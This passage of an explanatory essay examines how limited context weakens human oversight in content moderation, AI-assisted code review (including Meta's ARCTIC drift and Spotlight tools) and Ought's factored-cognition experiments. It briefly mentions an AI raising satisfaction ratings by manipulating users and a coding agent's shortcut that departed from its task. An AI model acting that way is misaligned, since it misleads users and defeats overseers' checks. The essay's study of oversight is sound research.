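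RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) notes that moderators also have to look at disturbing material, which often harms them. Showing them less of each case can reduce how much they see, and an image bank can save them from judging the same picture again. Meta gives repetitive reviews of graphic content as an example of work better suited to AI. But filtering out harmless posts could make each remaining hour of review more disturbing, even as moderators see less disturbing material in total.

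A platform could keep most reviews short by showing moderators the previous post only when it is likely to change their judgment. Xenos and colleagues trained a model to predict this from the comment alone. Given one comment that depended on context and one that didn't, the model ranked the first higher about 80% of the time. Such a model is probably least accurate on comments like "Great argument!", which give no sign that anything is missing.

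## Code review: looking where the AI points

Unlike content moderators, who often can't see the conversation around a post, programmers who review code can usually open the whole program. If they miss context, it is more likely because an AI has pointed them somewhere else than because they couldn't see it.

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change before it goes into a shared program, and approves it or asks for more work. The reviewer's screen normally shows little besides the lines that the author added, deleted or altered. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers at a large software company said that AI-assisted coding gives reviewers more and larger changes to read, from authors who take less care with their work.

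AI-written code often gets no independent review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. For 40.1% of the changes written by AI agents, only the developer who had requested the code examined it. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. Oversight may be recovering, since the share of agent-written changes that went in with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about the human level of 14% by early 2026. But Agarwal and colleagues warn that some of their trends reverse under other reasonable definitions, and that another study found oversight weakening over time.

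### What a reviewer needs to know

Suppose a function used to report an error when a customer had no orders, and a change makes it return an empty list instead. The new lines look tidy, but a reviewer can't tell from them alone whether the change is right. That depends on why the author wanted it, how the surrounding code treats empty lists, and whether anything else, such as a billing program, relied on the error to know when to stop.

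In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) observed, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft. They concluded that understanding the code and the change is the key to reviewing, and that the tools of the time did not meet most of reviewers' needs for understanding. According to a summary of later work in *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025), reviewers most need to know why the change was made, and they learn this mainly from the author's description.

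*Code Review Comprehension* (Wurzel Gonçalves, 2025) found that reviewers typically start by building context, then compare the change with the solution they expected and with an ideal one. A reviewer who goes straight to a highlighted line may skip the first step and so have nothing to compare the line with.

AI reviewers also struggle when the relevant facts are missing. In small experiments reported in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found five textbook bugs in every run, including a loop that stops one step early. Other bugs broke business rules that weren't in the code. Four models found these between 0% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and how obscure the rule was. A person who didn't know the rule would presumably struggle too.

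### An experiment with AI-written reviews

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how starting from an AI's review affects human reviewers. The 29 developers in the study, who had an average of 11 years' programming experience, reviewed programs of 75 to 528 lines, such as a stopwatch and a tic-tac-toe game. The researchers had planted problems in the programs. Some were bugs, but most were flaws that make code harder to maintain, such as duplicated code.

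The researchers analysed 72 reviews, 24 from each of three conditions. In the first, developers worked alone. In the second, they received a review by GPT-4 and could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own. In the third, the researchers wrote a review that covered every planted problem, had GPT-4 rephrase it, and told the developers that an AI had produced it. The third condition imitated a future tool that finds everything important.

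| | Working alone | With GPT-4's review | With a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in the review supplied | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied points that developers kept | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Points in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems found | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, across all 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes spent | 42 | 56 | 57 |

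The share of planted problems is a median, and the points and minutes are averages. Developers kept an average of 89% of GPT-4's points per review, and about 81% of its points across all reviews combined.

With GPT-4's help, developers reported more problems, but no more of those planted in the code, which two outside developers rated as the most serious. GPT-4's extra points were often minor, such as a request for more comments in code that was already clear. It missed a bug that made a number converter use base 8 for hexadecimal instead of base 16.

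With the AI's review, individual reviewers commented on about as many lines as without it, but they tended to choose the same lines as one another, so together they covered almost a quarter fewer. Two programmers who start from the same AI review are more likely to miss the same problems, so any team that has two people read each change loses some of the benefit of the second reader.

Developers who had GPT-4's review added about 4.7 points of their own, compared with 7.7 from developers working alone. Part of that drop is harmless, because the AI had already made some of the points they would have made. The planted problems are better evidence of what reviewers missed. GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of them on average, and developers working alone found half. If GPT-4 and the developers had missed problems independently of each other, they would have found about 71% together, but they found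 only 50%.

One explanation is that GPT-4 and the developers noticed the same easy problems, so there was little to gain from combining them. Tufano and colleagues favour the explanation that developers who saw the AI's review largely stopped searching elsewhere. The pattern of lines supports this, but the experiment is too small to settle the question. Its results are compatible with GPT-4's review either halving or doubling the odds that a developer would find a planted problem.

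Reviews took longer on average with the AI's help, though the difference could be chance. Even the complete AI review did not save people time. They still had to check each comment against the code, since they could not know that the review was complete.

The developers' main failing was that they didn't look hard enough where the AI had made no comment. The second readers of mammograms had a similar weakness. Missing context can't explain the developers' results, because every developer could open the whole program and run it. Automation bias comes closer to explaining them, but believing the AI's false comments was not the main problem.

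Showing more information on the screen would therefore have done little to help these developers. Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers read the code themselves before seeing the AI's review, much as MASAI's radiologists were told to look for themselves before seeing the AI's marks. This order is not expected to save time, but it keeps the reviewer's search independent of the AI's.

### Newer evidence on steered attention

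GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, and no one appears to have repeated the experiment with a newer one. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (October 2026) still relies on the experiment to warn against trusting AI reviews too much. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (October 2026) calls for controlled studies of automation bias and fatigue in people who review AI-written changes.

A better model would leave fewer serious problems outside the lines it marks, so reviewers who focus on those lines would miss fewer of them per review. But reviewers might also search the remaining lines less carefully, as people do when targets are rare. Only a new experiment could show which effect is larger.

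*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (Crupi, Tufano and Bavota, 2026) compares GPT-4 Turbo's reviews of 179 changes from open-source projects with the reviews people had already given them. GPT-4 Turbo raised only 10% of the issues the human reviewers had raised, but it made about 2.4 times as many suggestions as they did, and about 40% of a sample of its additional suggestions were worthwhile. If the overlap was this small in the earlier experiment, the developers had a lot to gain from combining their own search with the AI's, and the most likely reason they didn't is that they stopped searching. However, finding issues in a real project often depends on knowing its history, so the overlap was probably larger for the stopwatch program in that experiment.

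Programmers at work are much less receptive to AI comments than the 89% suggests. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that programmers adopted 16.6% of AI agents' suggestions, compared with 56.5% of human reviewers'. The 89% and the 16.6% measure different things, because keeping a comment in a review takes almost no effort, while acting on one means rewriting code. Doctors showed a similar gap when they discarded most AI drafts in their real inboxes. But a programmer who rejects a bad suggestion may still have directed their attention to the lines it concerned.

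People may not notice when a cue directs their attention. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study, developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written, although 62.5% said their approach hadn't changed. The extra attention may be useful if AI-written code has more errors.

Directing reviewers' attention can also help them. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) report an online experiment with 150 participants in which simply asking reviewers to focus on security raised their odds of finding a vulnerability about eightfold. Adding a security checklist made no significant further difference, even when it was tailored to the vulnerabilities in the change. Reviewers knew what kind of problem to look for but not where, so they still had to read the whole change. Tufano and colleagues also cite an experiment by Spadini and colleagues, with 85 participants,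 in which seeing an existing comment helped reviewers find some types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked.

### ARCTIC: intent, drift and a spotlight

*From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes ARCTIC, a system Meta's engineers built to work on changes written by AI coding agents. ARCTIC both points at lines and tries to supply the missing reasons.

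It first infers what the developer wanted. A summary of a change might mention a new five-second time limit on calls to an outside service, whereas the intent is to stop the app from freezing when that service doesn't respond. A language model infers the intent from the developer's conversation with the agent, the title and description of the change, any plan the agent wrote, and linked documents. The model isn't given the code, because it might then describe what the agent did instead of what the developer asked for. On 121 changes, about 88% of the intentions the model listed matched those a researcher had identified by hand, and it recovered about 88% of the researcher's list. Another model judged which intentions matched.

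ARCTIC then measures drift, or how far the code departs from that intent. One model reads only the code change and lists what it does. A second model compares this list with the intent and scores the drift from 0 to 100. The score rises if the agent left a request unmet or made a risky change that nobody asked for, but useful extras don't raise it. Maddila and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings of 118 changes, using five bands. The model chose the same band as the human raters 64% of the time, and most of its errors were off by one band. It correctly identified 84% of the worst cases but only about a third of those in the moderate and significant bands.

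This kind of check might have caught the fruit-fly agent's shortcut, because a list of what its code did would have differed from what the researchers asked for.

The last component, Spotlight, picks out the regions of a change that most need human review. One pass proposes regions, and a second keeps those that pass five checks, such as whether the claimed problem is real and whether a senior engineer would accept the comment. Spotlight then orders them by severity and shows the top few. Maddila and colleagues designed it to favour correctness, security and performance, because Meta's existing AI reviewer focused on different issues from human reviewers. Security made up 19% of human reviewers' comments but only 2% of the AI's, while best practices and standards made up 7% of the human comments and 31% of the AI's.

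Maddila and colleagues tested Spotlight on 208 changes in which human reviewers had found a real problem. In 9.8% of these changes, at least one of Spotlight's top five findings was in the right place. The figure for the existing AI reviewer was 3.0%. Both are far below the roughly 93% at which narrow review broke even in the invented example of 1,000 outputs. A programmer who read only Spotlight's top five regions would usually miss the problem a colleague had found.

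Even the 9.8% leaves out the hardest cases, because Maddila and colleagues removed problems that nobody could identify from the change alone. The test would not include a change that breaks a billing program elsewhere. Spotlight receives the change, its title and summary, the contents of the modified files and some coding rules, but not the unmodified files that may depend on them. But the test doesn't credit Spotlight for real problems that the human reviewers missed, so the figure may understate how useful its findings are.

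Spotlight was better at judging whether a change needed any comment. It flagged 58% of the 208 problem changes, but the published scores imply that it also flagged about 38% of 90 changes that seemed clean. The absence of a flag is therefore only weak evidence that a change is sound. Yet when drift is low and Spotlight marks no regions, ARCTIC lets the author declare the change correct and add it to the shared program without waiting for a colleague to read it.

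Programmers may also find highlights irritating. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) reports that 48 of 55 responses were negative after a different highlighting method was added to a review tool. Users complained that it marked routine code instead of the specific change likely to cause trouble. A highlight could also mark a line that had lowered the model's estimate of risk, and the tool didn't tell readers when this was the case. Unhappy users were probably more likely to respond, so the ratio is weak evidence about users in general.

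### What the rollout can show

Meta introduced ARCTIC in stages in the spring of 2026, and teams could choose to join the early-access programme. Engineers later undid 0.33% of the changes that authors had reviewed themselves, compared with 0.17% of standard changes. Meta attributed no defects to the self-reviewed changes.

The doubled revert rate could easily be due to chance. One revert in 300 changes would give 0.33%, and Maddila and colleagues do not report how many changes were self-reviewed. In a typical week late in the rollout, 78 authors completed a self-review. The rate is still a little worrying, because only changes that had passed ARCTIC's checks could skip review by a colleague, and those should be safer than average. The volunteers may also have differed from other engineers in ways that raise the rate, such as working on experimental products where people undo changes freely.

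The absence of attributed defects is weaker evidence than it sounds. Someone has to notice a defect and trace it to a particular change, which may take months. With few changes and a low defect rate, there might have been no defects to find. Enthusiastic volunteers might also check their own code more carefully than engineers whose employer requires them to use the system.

Self-selection also affects the evidence that the drift score improves code. Maddila and colleagues compared 94 revisions by authors who used an interface that displayed the score with 99 by authors who didn't. Drift fell by 5.76 points more in the first group. But authors chose which interface to use, so those who saw the score may have been more conscientious or had easier changes to fix. The result is also borderline, because the reported p-value of 0.026 comes from a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement.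 The usual two-sided test would give about 0.05. Authors also saw the same score that the researchers measured, so they may have worked to improve the score rather than to do what the developer originally wanted.

Engineers gave the inferred intents a thumbs-up in 101 of 112 votes. Voting was optional, and an engineer who wasn't involved in the original request may not have known whether the inferred intent was right.

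Despite these weaknesses, inferring the intent is sensible. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, argue that reviewers often don't know why a change exists or how it affects the program's behaviour, and that review tools should carry such information from one stage to the next. When an agent writes the code, much of the reasoning is in a chat that the reviewer would not normally see. A short statement of intent gives the reviewer something to compare the code with, and takes far less time to read than the chat.

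A reviewer can learn from the intent what the developer asked for, but not whether the request was wise or what else depends on the code. About one in eight of the inferred intentions matched nothing on the researcher's list, and a reviewer who trusts a wrong one will judge the code against the wrong standard. Someone reviewing their own change gains less from seeing the intent than a colleague would, because they already know what they wanted. The drift score is more useful to them, but they may have overlooked the same requirements as the agent.

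### Patches that gave reviewers more to check

Meta has stronger evidence on a simpler tool, because it randomly assigned people to conditions. When a reviewer comments on a change, the tool writes a patch, a small piece of replacement code meant to fix the problem. Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues ran two trials in late 2024 to test whether these patches slowed review (*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*, 2025).

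In the first trial, both the author and the reviewer saw the patch GPT-4o had written. Changes stayed in review 5.5% longer, and reviewers spent 6.7% longer looking at them. Reviewers said they felt compelled to check any AI patch before accepting a change, so they were reviewing the AI's code as well as the author's.

For the second trial, the team collapsed the patches on the reviewer's screen, so reviewers saw a patch only if they opened it. Authors still saw the patches in full. There was no longer a significant slowdown, though the results don't rule out one of about 5%. Authors applied the patches at about the same rate as before, roughly one for every ten comments that called for a fix.

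Showing reviewers less seems to have helped here. The hidden material was an AI's proposed answer to a comment the reviewer had already made, so hiding it removed none of the context needed to judge the author's code. However, reviewers who checked the AI's patches may have stopped some bad ones, and after the redesign that job fell mainly to authors and automatic tests. The trials measured review time but not errors, so it is unclear whether the redesign let more mistakes through.

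### Splitting a change by purpose

Code can be divided into smaller pieces for review without hiding its context. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 28 professional developers and graduate students, using a small arcade game written in Java. No AI was involved. Participants first added three features to the game to learn its code. They then reviewed about 100 changed lines in seven files, which contained three planted defects.

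Some of the lines gave one of the game's enemies a new behavior, and others tidied up a method that all the enemies shared. Half of the participants received all the lines as one change, and the other half received them as two changes, one for each purpose. Everyone could open the rest of the project's code.

| | One mixed change | Two separate changes |
|---|---|---|
| Planted defects found (of 42 possible) | 20 | 17 |
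| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Average review time | 14 minutes | 13 minutes |

Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant, and it is based on seven false alarms in total. The difference in defects found could easily be due to chance, but the experiment was also too small to rule out a real drop. The result shows that splitting can make reviewers more precise, but not that it helps them catch more errors.

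Screen recordings show that people with separate changes more often opened related files to see what called the code or what it affected, which may explain why precision improved. One participant with the mixed change wrongly complained that only one class, or component, used a certain method. Opening the other classes that used it would have prevented the mistake. People seem to have been more willing to look outside a change when it was smaller and had a clear purpose. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the AI's comments drew people towards particular lines.

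Di Biase and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Tao and Kim, in which students did review tasks better when changes were separated and took about as long. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared 516 reviews in the Chromium OS project that caught a security defect with 374 that let one through. Reviewers were less likely to catch the defect when a change spread over more directories. Such changes may be harder to review for reasons besides mixing unrelated work, but the paper recommends keeping unrelated changes separate when possible.

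Splitting a change by purpose and highlighting fragments of it both give the reviewer less to read at a time, but they leave out different things. The two separate changes in the arcade game together contained every altered line, so no code escaped review because of a wrong guess about where the defects were. Highlighting depends on that guess, and an AI that has misunderstood part of a program may write faulty code there and also fail to highlight it.

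A reviewer can also judge a coherent part by its purpose. They can check whether the new enemy behaves as intended and trace the code responsible. Five highlighted regions from five files may have no common purpose, so the reviewer can check each for obvious faults but not whether the change as a whole works. Code that must work together usually serves the same purpose, so splitting the work by purpose puts many errors inside one part that would otherwise span several. For example, a function that returns metres and the new code that expects feet would probably be in the same change.

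An author or an AI may still split a change badly, by putting two dependent pieces of code in separate changes or by describing a part so poorly that the reviewer loses sight of what the check is for. The experiment also favored splitting, because the same person reviewed both parts. If each part had gone to a different reviewer, both reviewers could have missed a conflict between the parts unless one of them opened the other's change.

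## Factored cognition: solving problems with workers who each see one piece

In the arcade-game experiment, one person reviewed both halves of the change and could open the rest of the code. Factored cognition deliberately removes both safeguards by giving each worker one piece, which they should be able to finish without seeing the rest. Ought, a non-profit that researched AI alignment, spent several years testing whether people could solve hard problems this way.

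Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. Someone has 15 minutes to answer a question about a field of physics they have never heard of, but they can give tasks to 100 very fast copies of themselves, each of whom also has 15 minutes. If each copy can call on 100 more, 10,101 people are working on the question, and together they put in about 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. However, none of them works on it for more than 15 minutes, which isn't long enough to learn the field.

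### Iterated amplification

What such a group could achieve matters for iterated amplification, a way of training AI described in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018). Training an AI requires some way to tell good answers from bad ones. A computer can score a game of Go, and people can label photographs, but nobody can quickly judge an economic policy. Developers may then train the AI on something easier to measure, such as how satisfied users say they are. An AI that gets very good at raising satisfaction ratings may do so by manipulating users.

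In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question with help from copies of the AI in training. The person thinks of a useful subquestion and a copy answers it. After several rounds, the person answers the original question, and the AI learns to give that answer directly. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses "amplification" for the first half of this cycle, in which a person answers a question with access to a model.

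At first the AI's answers are random and don't help, so the person can answer only easy questions, and the AI learns to copy those answers. The person can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones for the AI to answer, and the AI learns the answers to the harder questions too. To save the person's time, a second model learns to predict which subquestions the person would ask and how they would combine the answers. If all goes well, the AI ends up answering roughly as an enormous team of copies of the person would.

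Christiano and colleagues use the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. A simplified part of their tree of questions looks like this:

- Which design is better?
  - Which would be more useful?
    - How many people would use each one?
    - How often would each be out of service?
  - Which would cost less?
    - What would each cost to build?
      - What did comparable projects cost?
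      - How does this project differ from them?
    - What would each cost to maintain?
  - What could go wrong with each?

Each worker passes an answer up to the next. Suppose one worker finds that comparable tram lines cost $50 million a kilometre, and another finds that a tunnel makes the first design 40% more expensive. The worker above them combines these findings and reports a building cost of $700 million for a ten-kilometre line. The next worker up adds the cost of maintenance. The person at the top receives short answers about usefulness, cost and risk and weighs them against each other, which involves value judgements as well as facts.

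A tree like this is prone to cross-part errors. If the worker who forecasts passenger numbers assumes a tram every five minutes, and the one who prices the trams assumes one every ten, the design will look better than it is, even if both workers were careful. The person at the top can catch the mismatch only if the workers pass their assumptions up the tree with their answers, or if someone thinks to ask whether the assumptions match.

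### Why the tasks were narrow

Ought wanted narrow tasks partly because they produce training data. Teaching a model to deliberate requires examples of people deliberating, and the only concrete way Ought knew to get them was to record people taking explicit actions in narrow contexts. It is much easier to collect thousands of records of 15-minute tasks than of ten-year projects.

Narrow tasks also help when there is too much material for one person to read. Christiano and colleagues give the example of asking about the biggest risks in a hundred-page design document. Answering requires understanding the whole document, but a person may be able to split the question into smaller ones after reading only a few passages.

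A stricter version of the proposal, called low-bandwidth oversight, lets each worker receive only very short messages, for security. A person who reads a long text from an untrustworthy source may fall for a clever argument in it, and so may a model trained to imitate that person. Short messages offer fewer ways to mislead a worker, and the designers might be able to test how a worker responds to every possible message. Workers could still handle long texts by using pointers, labels that stand for a text and let a worker pass it on without opening it. Ought built pointers into Mosaic, its prototype software for trees of questions.

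The messages would have to be extremely short for anyone to test them all. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, a computer could run through the billion possible three-word messages, but very few useful tasks fit into three words. There are 10<sup>30</sup> possible ten-word messages, too many for a computer to test.

Showing workers only short messages protects them from long, persuasive texts but makes them more vulnerable to selective quotation. Someone can choose a few words that give a false impression, and the worker can't see the surrounding text that would correct it.

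### Judging film reviews one step at a time

Christiano and colleagues tested their training method on five artificial tasks, with a fixed program in place of the person. In one task, the AI received a table that sent each of 64 numbers to another number, and had to work out where a given number would end up after many moves. The program split a question about 16 moves into one about where the first eight lead and another about where the next eight lead from there. The AI learned the five tasks almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the splitting program per task, while the other AI needed tens of millions of correct answers.

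Each of these tasks has a known way to split it. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments give no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real-world problems.

Ought set out to test that with people. By mid-2018 it had run only informal trials in which one person broke down the whole problem, and it wanted to know how much harder the work would be if the workers were truly isolated. Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020) explains that Ought's later experiments used no machine learning and were meant to show whether amplification and related methods, such as debate between AIs, were viable.

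Ought's *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) reports the main experiment. An Ought employee read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The employee then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true, using several subclaims, each backed by short quotes from the review. A second person who had read the review chose other quotes to rebut the argument.

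Each judge saw only one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. Some judges saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotes and estimated how likely that subclaim was. A claim passed only if the judges found every step likely enough.

The analysis covers 49 claims, 25 of them false. People who saw only a claim did no better than chance at judging whether it was true. The results for the full arguments depended heavily on how Ought combined the judges' ratings.

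| Rule for passing a claim | True claims passed (of 24) | False claims passed (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: for each step, almost every rating is above 23% | 10 | 1 |
| Looser: for each step, about three-quarters of ratings are above 50% | 12 | 9 |

The strict rule stopped 24 of the 25 false claims, but it also stopped more than half of the true ones. Each argument received about 32 ratings, and one very sceptical judge could get it rejected. Ought picked this rule to let few false claims through, and did so after seeing the data, so the rule would probably do worse on new claims. Under the looser rule, the method was right less than 60% of the time.

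The judges' ratings distinguished false claims from true ones to some extent. Nine of the false claims, but only one of the true ones, had a step that about a quarter or more of its judges rated below 25%. However, the experiment did not show that splitting the arguments further helped. The best rule was right 65% of the time when judges saw the main claim with a few quotes and no subclaims, and 69% of the time for the full arguments. Ought could not tell whether the difference was real.

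It is also unclear how much harm the isolation did. No comparison group of ordinary participants read the whole reviews and judged the same claims, so some of the errors may have come from hard questions or careless judges. The isolation was also imperfect, because many participants judged more than one step of the same argument. Ought tried to avoid this and excluded ratings from people who said it had affected them.

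### What the isolated judges missed

Ought examined the nine false claims that passed under the looser rule. One was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The film reviewer was mocking immature adults, one of whom had graduated from college, but the quotes didn't show this.

The judges of this claim lacked context because the person writing the rebuttal, who had read the whole review, could quote only 200 characters of it. Ought found that in some cases a quote of about 300 characters would have corrected the false impression, while in others the relevant evidence was scattered through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters. Asking more judges would not have helped much, because they would all have seen the same misleading quotes.

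Another false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world even though China had banned the film. The subclaims established that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. But the reviewer was excited that the film's artistic treatment of history was spreading. The judges didn't notice that none of the subclaims linked the excitement to the politics.

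Unlike the first error, this one could be seen on the judges' screens, which showed the claim and all the subclaims with one link missing. Ought concluded that judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine cases. Radiologists and doctors had similar trouble when an AI failed to mark a cancer or to ask a patient a necessary question. The person writing the rebuttal could have pointed out the gap in a sentence, but the rules allowed only quotes from the review. Letting people explain their objections might fix some of these errors without showing judges any more of the review.

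The judges also rejected 12 true claims under the looser rule. In half of these cases, the evidence was too indirect or ambiguous to fit into a small argument. For example, one reviewer never said outright that a film was good, but spent a paragraph describing how its heroine endures a racist at the nursing home where she works, a driver whose truck belches smoke, and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. The reviewer's admiration is clear from the paragraph as a whole but not from any single sentence. Mistakes by the people who built the arguments contributed to eight of the 12 rejections.

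The experiment also shows how hard it would be to get both security and context. Judges saw 400 to 600 characters of argument, about 70 to 100 words. That is far too much for anyone to test every possible message, but it was too little to expose a quote taken out of context.

### Passing a program from hand to hand

Ought's relay experiment limited people's time rather than what they could see. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes how 103 volunteer programmers worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of math puzzles solved by writing code. Each player had ten minutes with a problem and then passed the code and a shared document of notes to someone new.

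The players started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem. Goldhaber and Evans estimate that one of these players working alone would have taken 20 to 90 minutes per problem, so many of the problems probably received enough time for one person to solve them. But the researchers did not run a proper comparison, and the time was spread unevenly, with 15 of the problems having five players or fewer.

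One problem passed through 41 players, who worked on it for almost seven hours. They made substantial progress, but the last player's program still had a mistake in one line, which wrongly marked the first digit of a number as absent. Each player could see that line and had the information needed to recognise the mistake, but doing so required understanding both the problem and the code, which was difficult in ten minutes.

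One participant said that some problems came with a ten-page document that could take the entire turn to read. The participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear next step. For example, one problem needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and a programmer could write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

So the relay worked when someone had already found a self-contained piece, but it worked badly for finding such pieces and for tracking down a fault that could be anywhere. Goldhaber and Evans warn that the players were inexperienced and might have developed better methods with practice. Some had started to label their notes so that later players would know what to skip.

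### Earlier evidence from crowd work

Companies and researchers split work among online crowd workers long before Ought's experiments. This works well for labelling photographs, where one label doesn't depend on another.

More complicated projects are harder to divide. Valentine, Retelny and colleagues argue in *Flash Organizations* that workflows made of small tasks suit only goals simple enough to plan fully in advance. They instead organised crowd workers into teams with roles and a hierarchy, so that the workers could change the plan as they went. Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018) argue in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* that fixed workflows constrain complex work because workers cannot adapt the pieces when the plan turns out to be wrong. Workers in a tree of questions likewise need some way to tell whoever asked a subquestion that it makes no sense.

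In *Dropping the Baton?*, Li, Manns and colleagues (2019) had crowd workers use 15 intelligence reports to find the target of a bomb in a fictional terrorist plot. The workers already knew the names of four terrorists. One group rated which reports were relevant, the next extracted facts from the relevant ones, and later groups sorted the facts and chose the most likely target.

When each worker read one report at a time, the first group rejected two relevant reports because they referred to the terrorists by aliases, which a different report explained. The workers may have read the two reports well, but they could not have known that the people in them were the suspects. The group also rejected a third relevant report, which gave a terrorist's real name. That name was in the workers' instructions, so they missed it through inattention rather than lack of context.

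Later workers corrected some of the errors by discarding irrelevant facts that earlier workers had let through. But the facts in the three rejected reports never reached the people who extracted evidence. When work passes in only one direction, it is easier to remove information that doesn't belong than to restore information that has been lost.

None of the groups that built on other workers' results found the right answer, the New York Stock Exchange, but those that handled one or three items at a time settled on places near it. Li and colleagues do not report that workers who received everything at once did as well, and they conclude that the best amount of context depends on the task. More context can overwhelm people who have only a few minutes, as the relay players found. The mystery was also hard for a single dedicated analyst, so isolation doesn't fully explain the workers' failure.

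### Giving workers a view of the whole

Workers may not need to see everything if they can see a good summary. Verroios and Bernstein (2014), in *Context Trees*, asked crowd workers to rate how important each scene was in a 104-minute film and each passage in a short detective story. In the story, two police officers disagree about whether a man was already dead when they reached him in a burning flat. He felt cold to one officer because she had just been touching a hot wall, and warm to the other because that officer had been packing snow onto someone else's burns. A worker who sees only the passage with the snow has little reason to think it matters.

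In a context tree, workers first summarise a few neighbouring passages each. Others combine those summaries into ones that cover longer stretches, until one covers the whole story. Workers then go back down the tree, reading the overall summary and those beneath it before they rate individual passages. Workers who used this method put the scene with the snow among the five most important passages. Experienced reviewers who had read the whole story did the same.

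Verroios and Bernstein compared workers who used the tree with workers who saw only four neighbouring scenes and workers who saw everything. For the film, workers with the tree picked 1.5 to 4 times as many of the experts' top scenes as those who saw only four. When choosing more than about five scenes, workers with the tree did nearly as well as people who had watched the whole film.

The summaries were expensive to produce. Rating the film cost $60 with isolated workers, $80 with workers who watched all of it, and $210 with the tree. For a film of this length, having people watch all of it was cheaper and slightly better than using the tree. The method makes sense only when the material is too long for anyone to get through, which is also the situation iterated amplification is meant for.

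These results support splitting up work, as long as someone summarizes the whole and shares the summary with the workers. This requirement conflicts with the original idea of factored cognition, in which a worker should not need the bigger picture. Sharing one summary also weakens the security argument, since a misleading summary would reach every worker. Rating a scene's importance is also easier than finding an error, because a summary is likely to mention important events but may leave out the small inconsistency that reveals a mistake.

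### Connections that nobody planned

A deeper objection to factored cognition is that people often understand things by noticing connections they weren't looking for. An accountant who has read a company's lease may notice that an invoice shows a different address, even though nobody asked whether the two matched. Under factored cognition, the worker who reads the lease answers one question and never sees the invoice. Whoever sees the invoice would have to ask about the lease, and would do so only if they already suspected a problem.

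The aliases in the terrorist plot fit this objection well. An analyst who read all 15 reports could have recognised the aliases on sight. For isolated workers to do the same, somebody would have had to think to ask whether any suspects used other names, then send the answer to everyone reading a report.

Supporters can reply that workers in a large enough tree can compare every piece with every other, without anyone having to notice a connection first. Fifteen reports make only 105 pairs, so a different worker could check each pair, and one of them would see an alias next to its explanation. A thousand pages make about 500,000 pairs, too many for people to check but not for cheap AI workers.

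This works less well when a connection involves more than two pieces. To solve the detective story, a reader has to combine the snow, the hot wall and the officers' disagreement. There are 3,654 ways to choose three passages from the story's 29, and about 166 million ways to choose three pages from 1,000. False alarms also add up. If workers wrongly reported a connection in 1% of the 500,000 pairs, someone would have to sort through 5,000 false reports. A good manager would compare only the promising combinations, but choosing them takes some of the broad understanding that the tree was supposed to replace.

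Christiano and colleagues also reply that splitting a problem doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies of the AI working together do only 10% better than one copy, the AI can learn from their answers, and the next round can start with the improved AI. The copies can also work one after another, and unlike people in a large organisation, they have no careers to protect and no office politics. They accept that solving the pieces of a problem independently can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole, but point out that the trained AI is free to learn its own, more holistic way of reaching the answers.

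The AI still learns from the tree's answers. If the isolated workers miss a connection, their answer will be wrong, and training will push the AI towards that answer even if the AI could have noticed the connection alone. Small gains can build up over many rounds only if the team keeps doing better than a single copy of the AI.

Errors can also build up. EleutherAI's *Factored Cognition* tried splitting arithmetic problems with GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and found that it made more mistakes as the problems needed more levels of splitting. Every step had to be right for the final answer to be right. Today's models are far better at arithmetic, but even a model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time would get every step of a 1,000-step problem right only 37% of the time. Having several workers do each step and vote would remove many random slips, but not errors caused by missing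 context, which the workers would tend to share.

Human trials can't settle how a very large tree would perform. The film-review arguments had about four steps on average, and the relay players had little chance to practise. Ought had planned to postpone extensive experiments until its software could automate part of the work by reusing earlier answers. If a single AI model did every task, designers could also spend months refining one set of instructions for all the workers, which no volunteer group could do.

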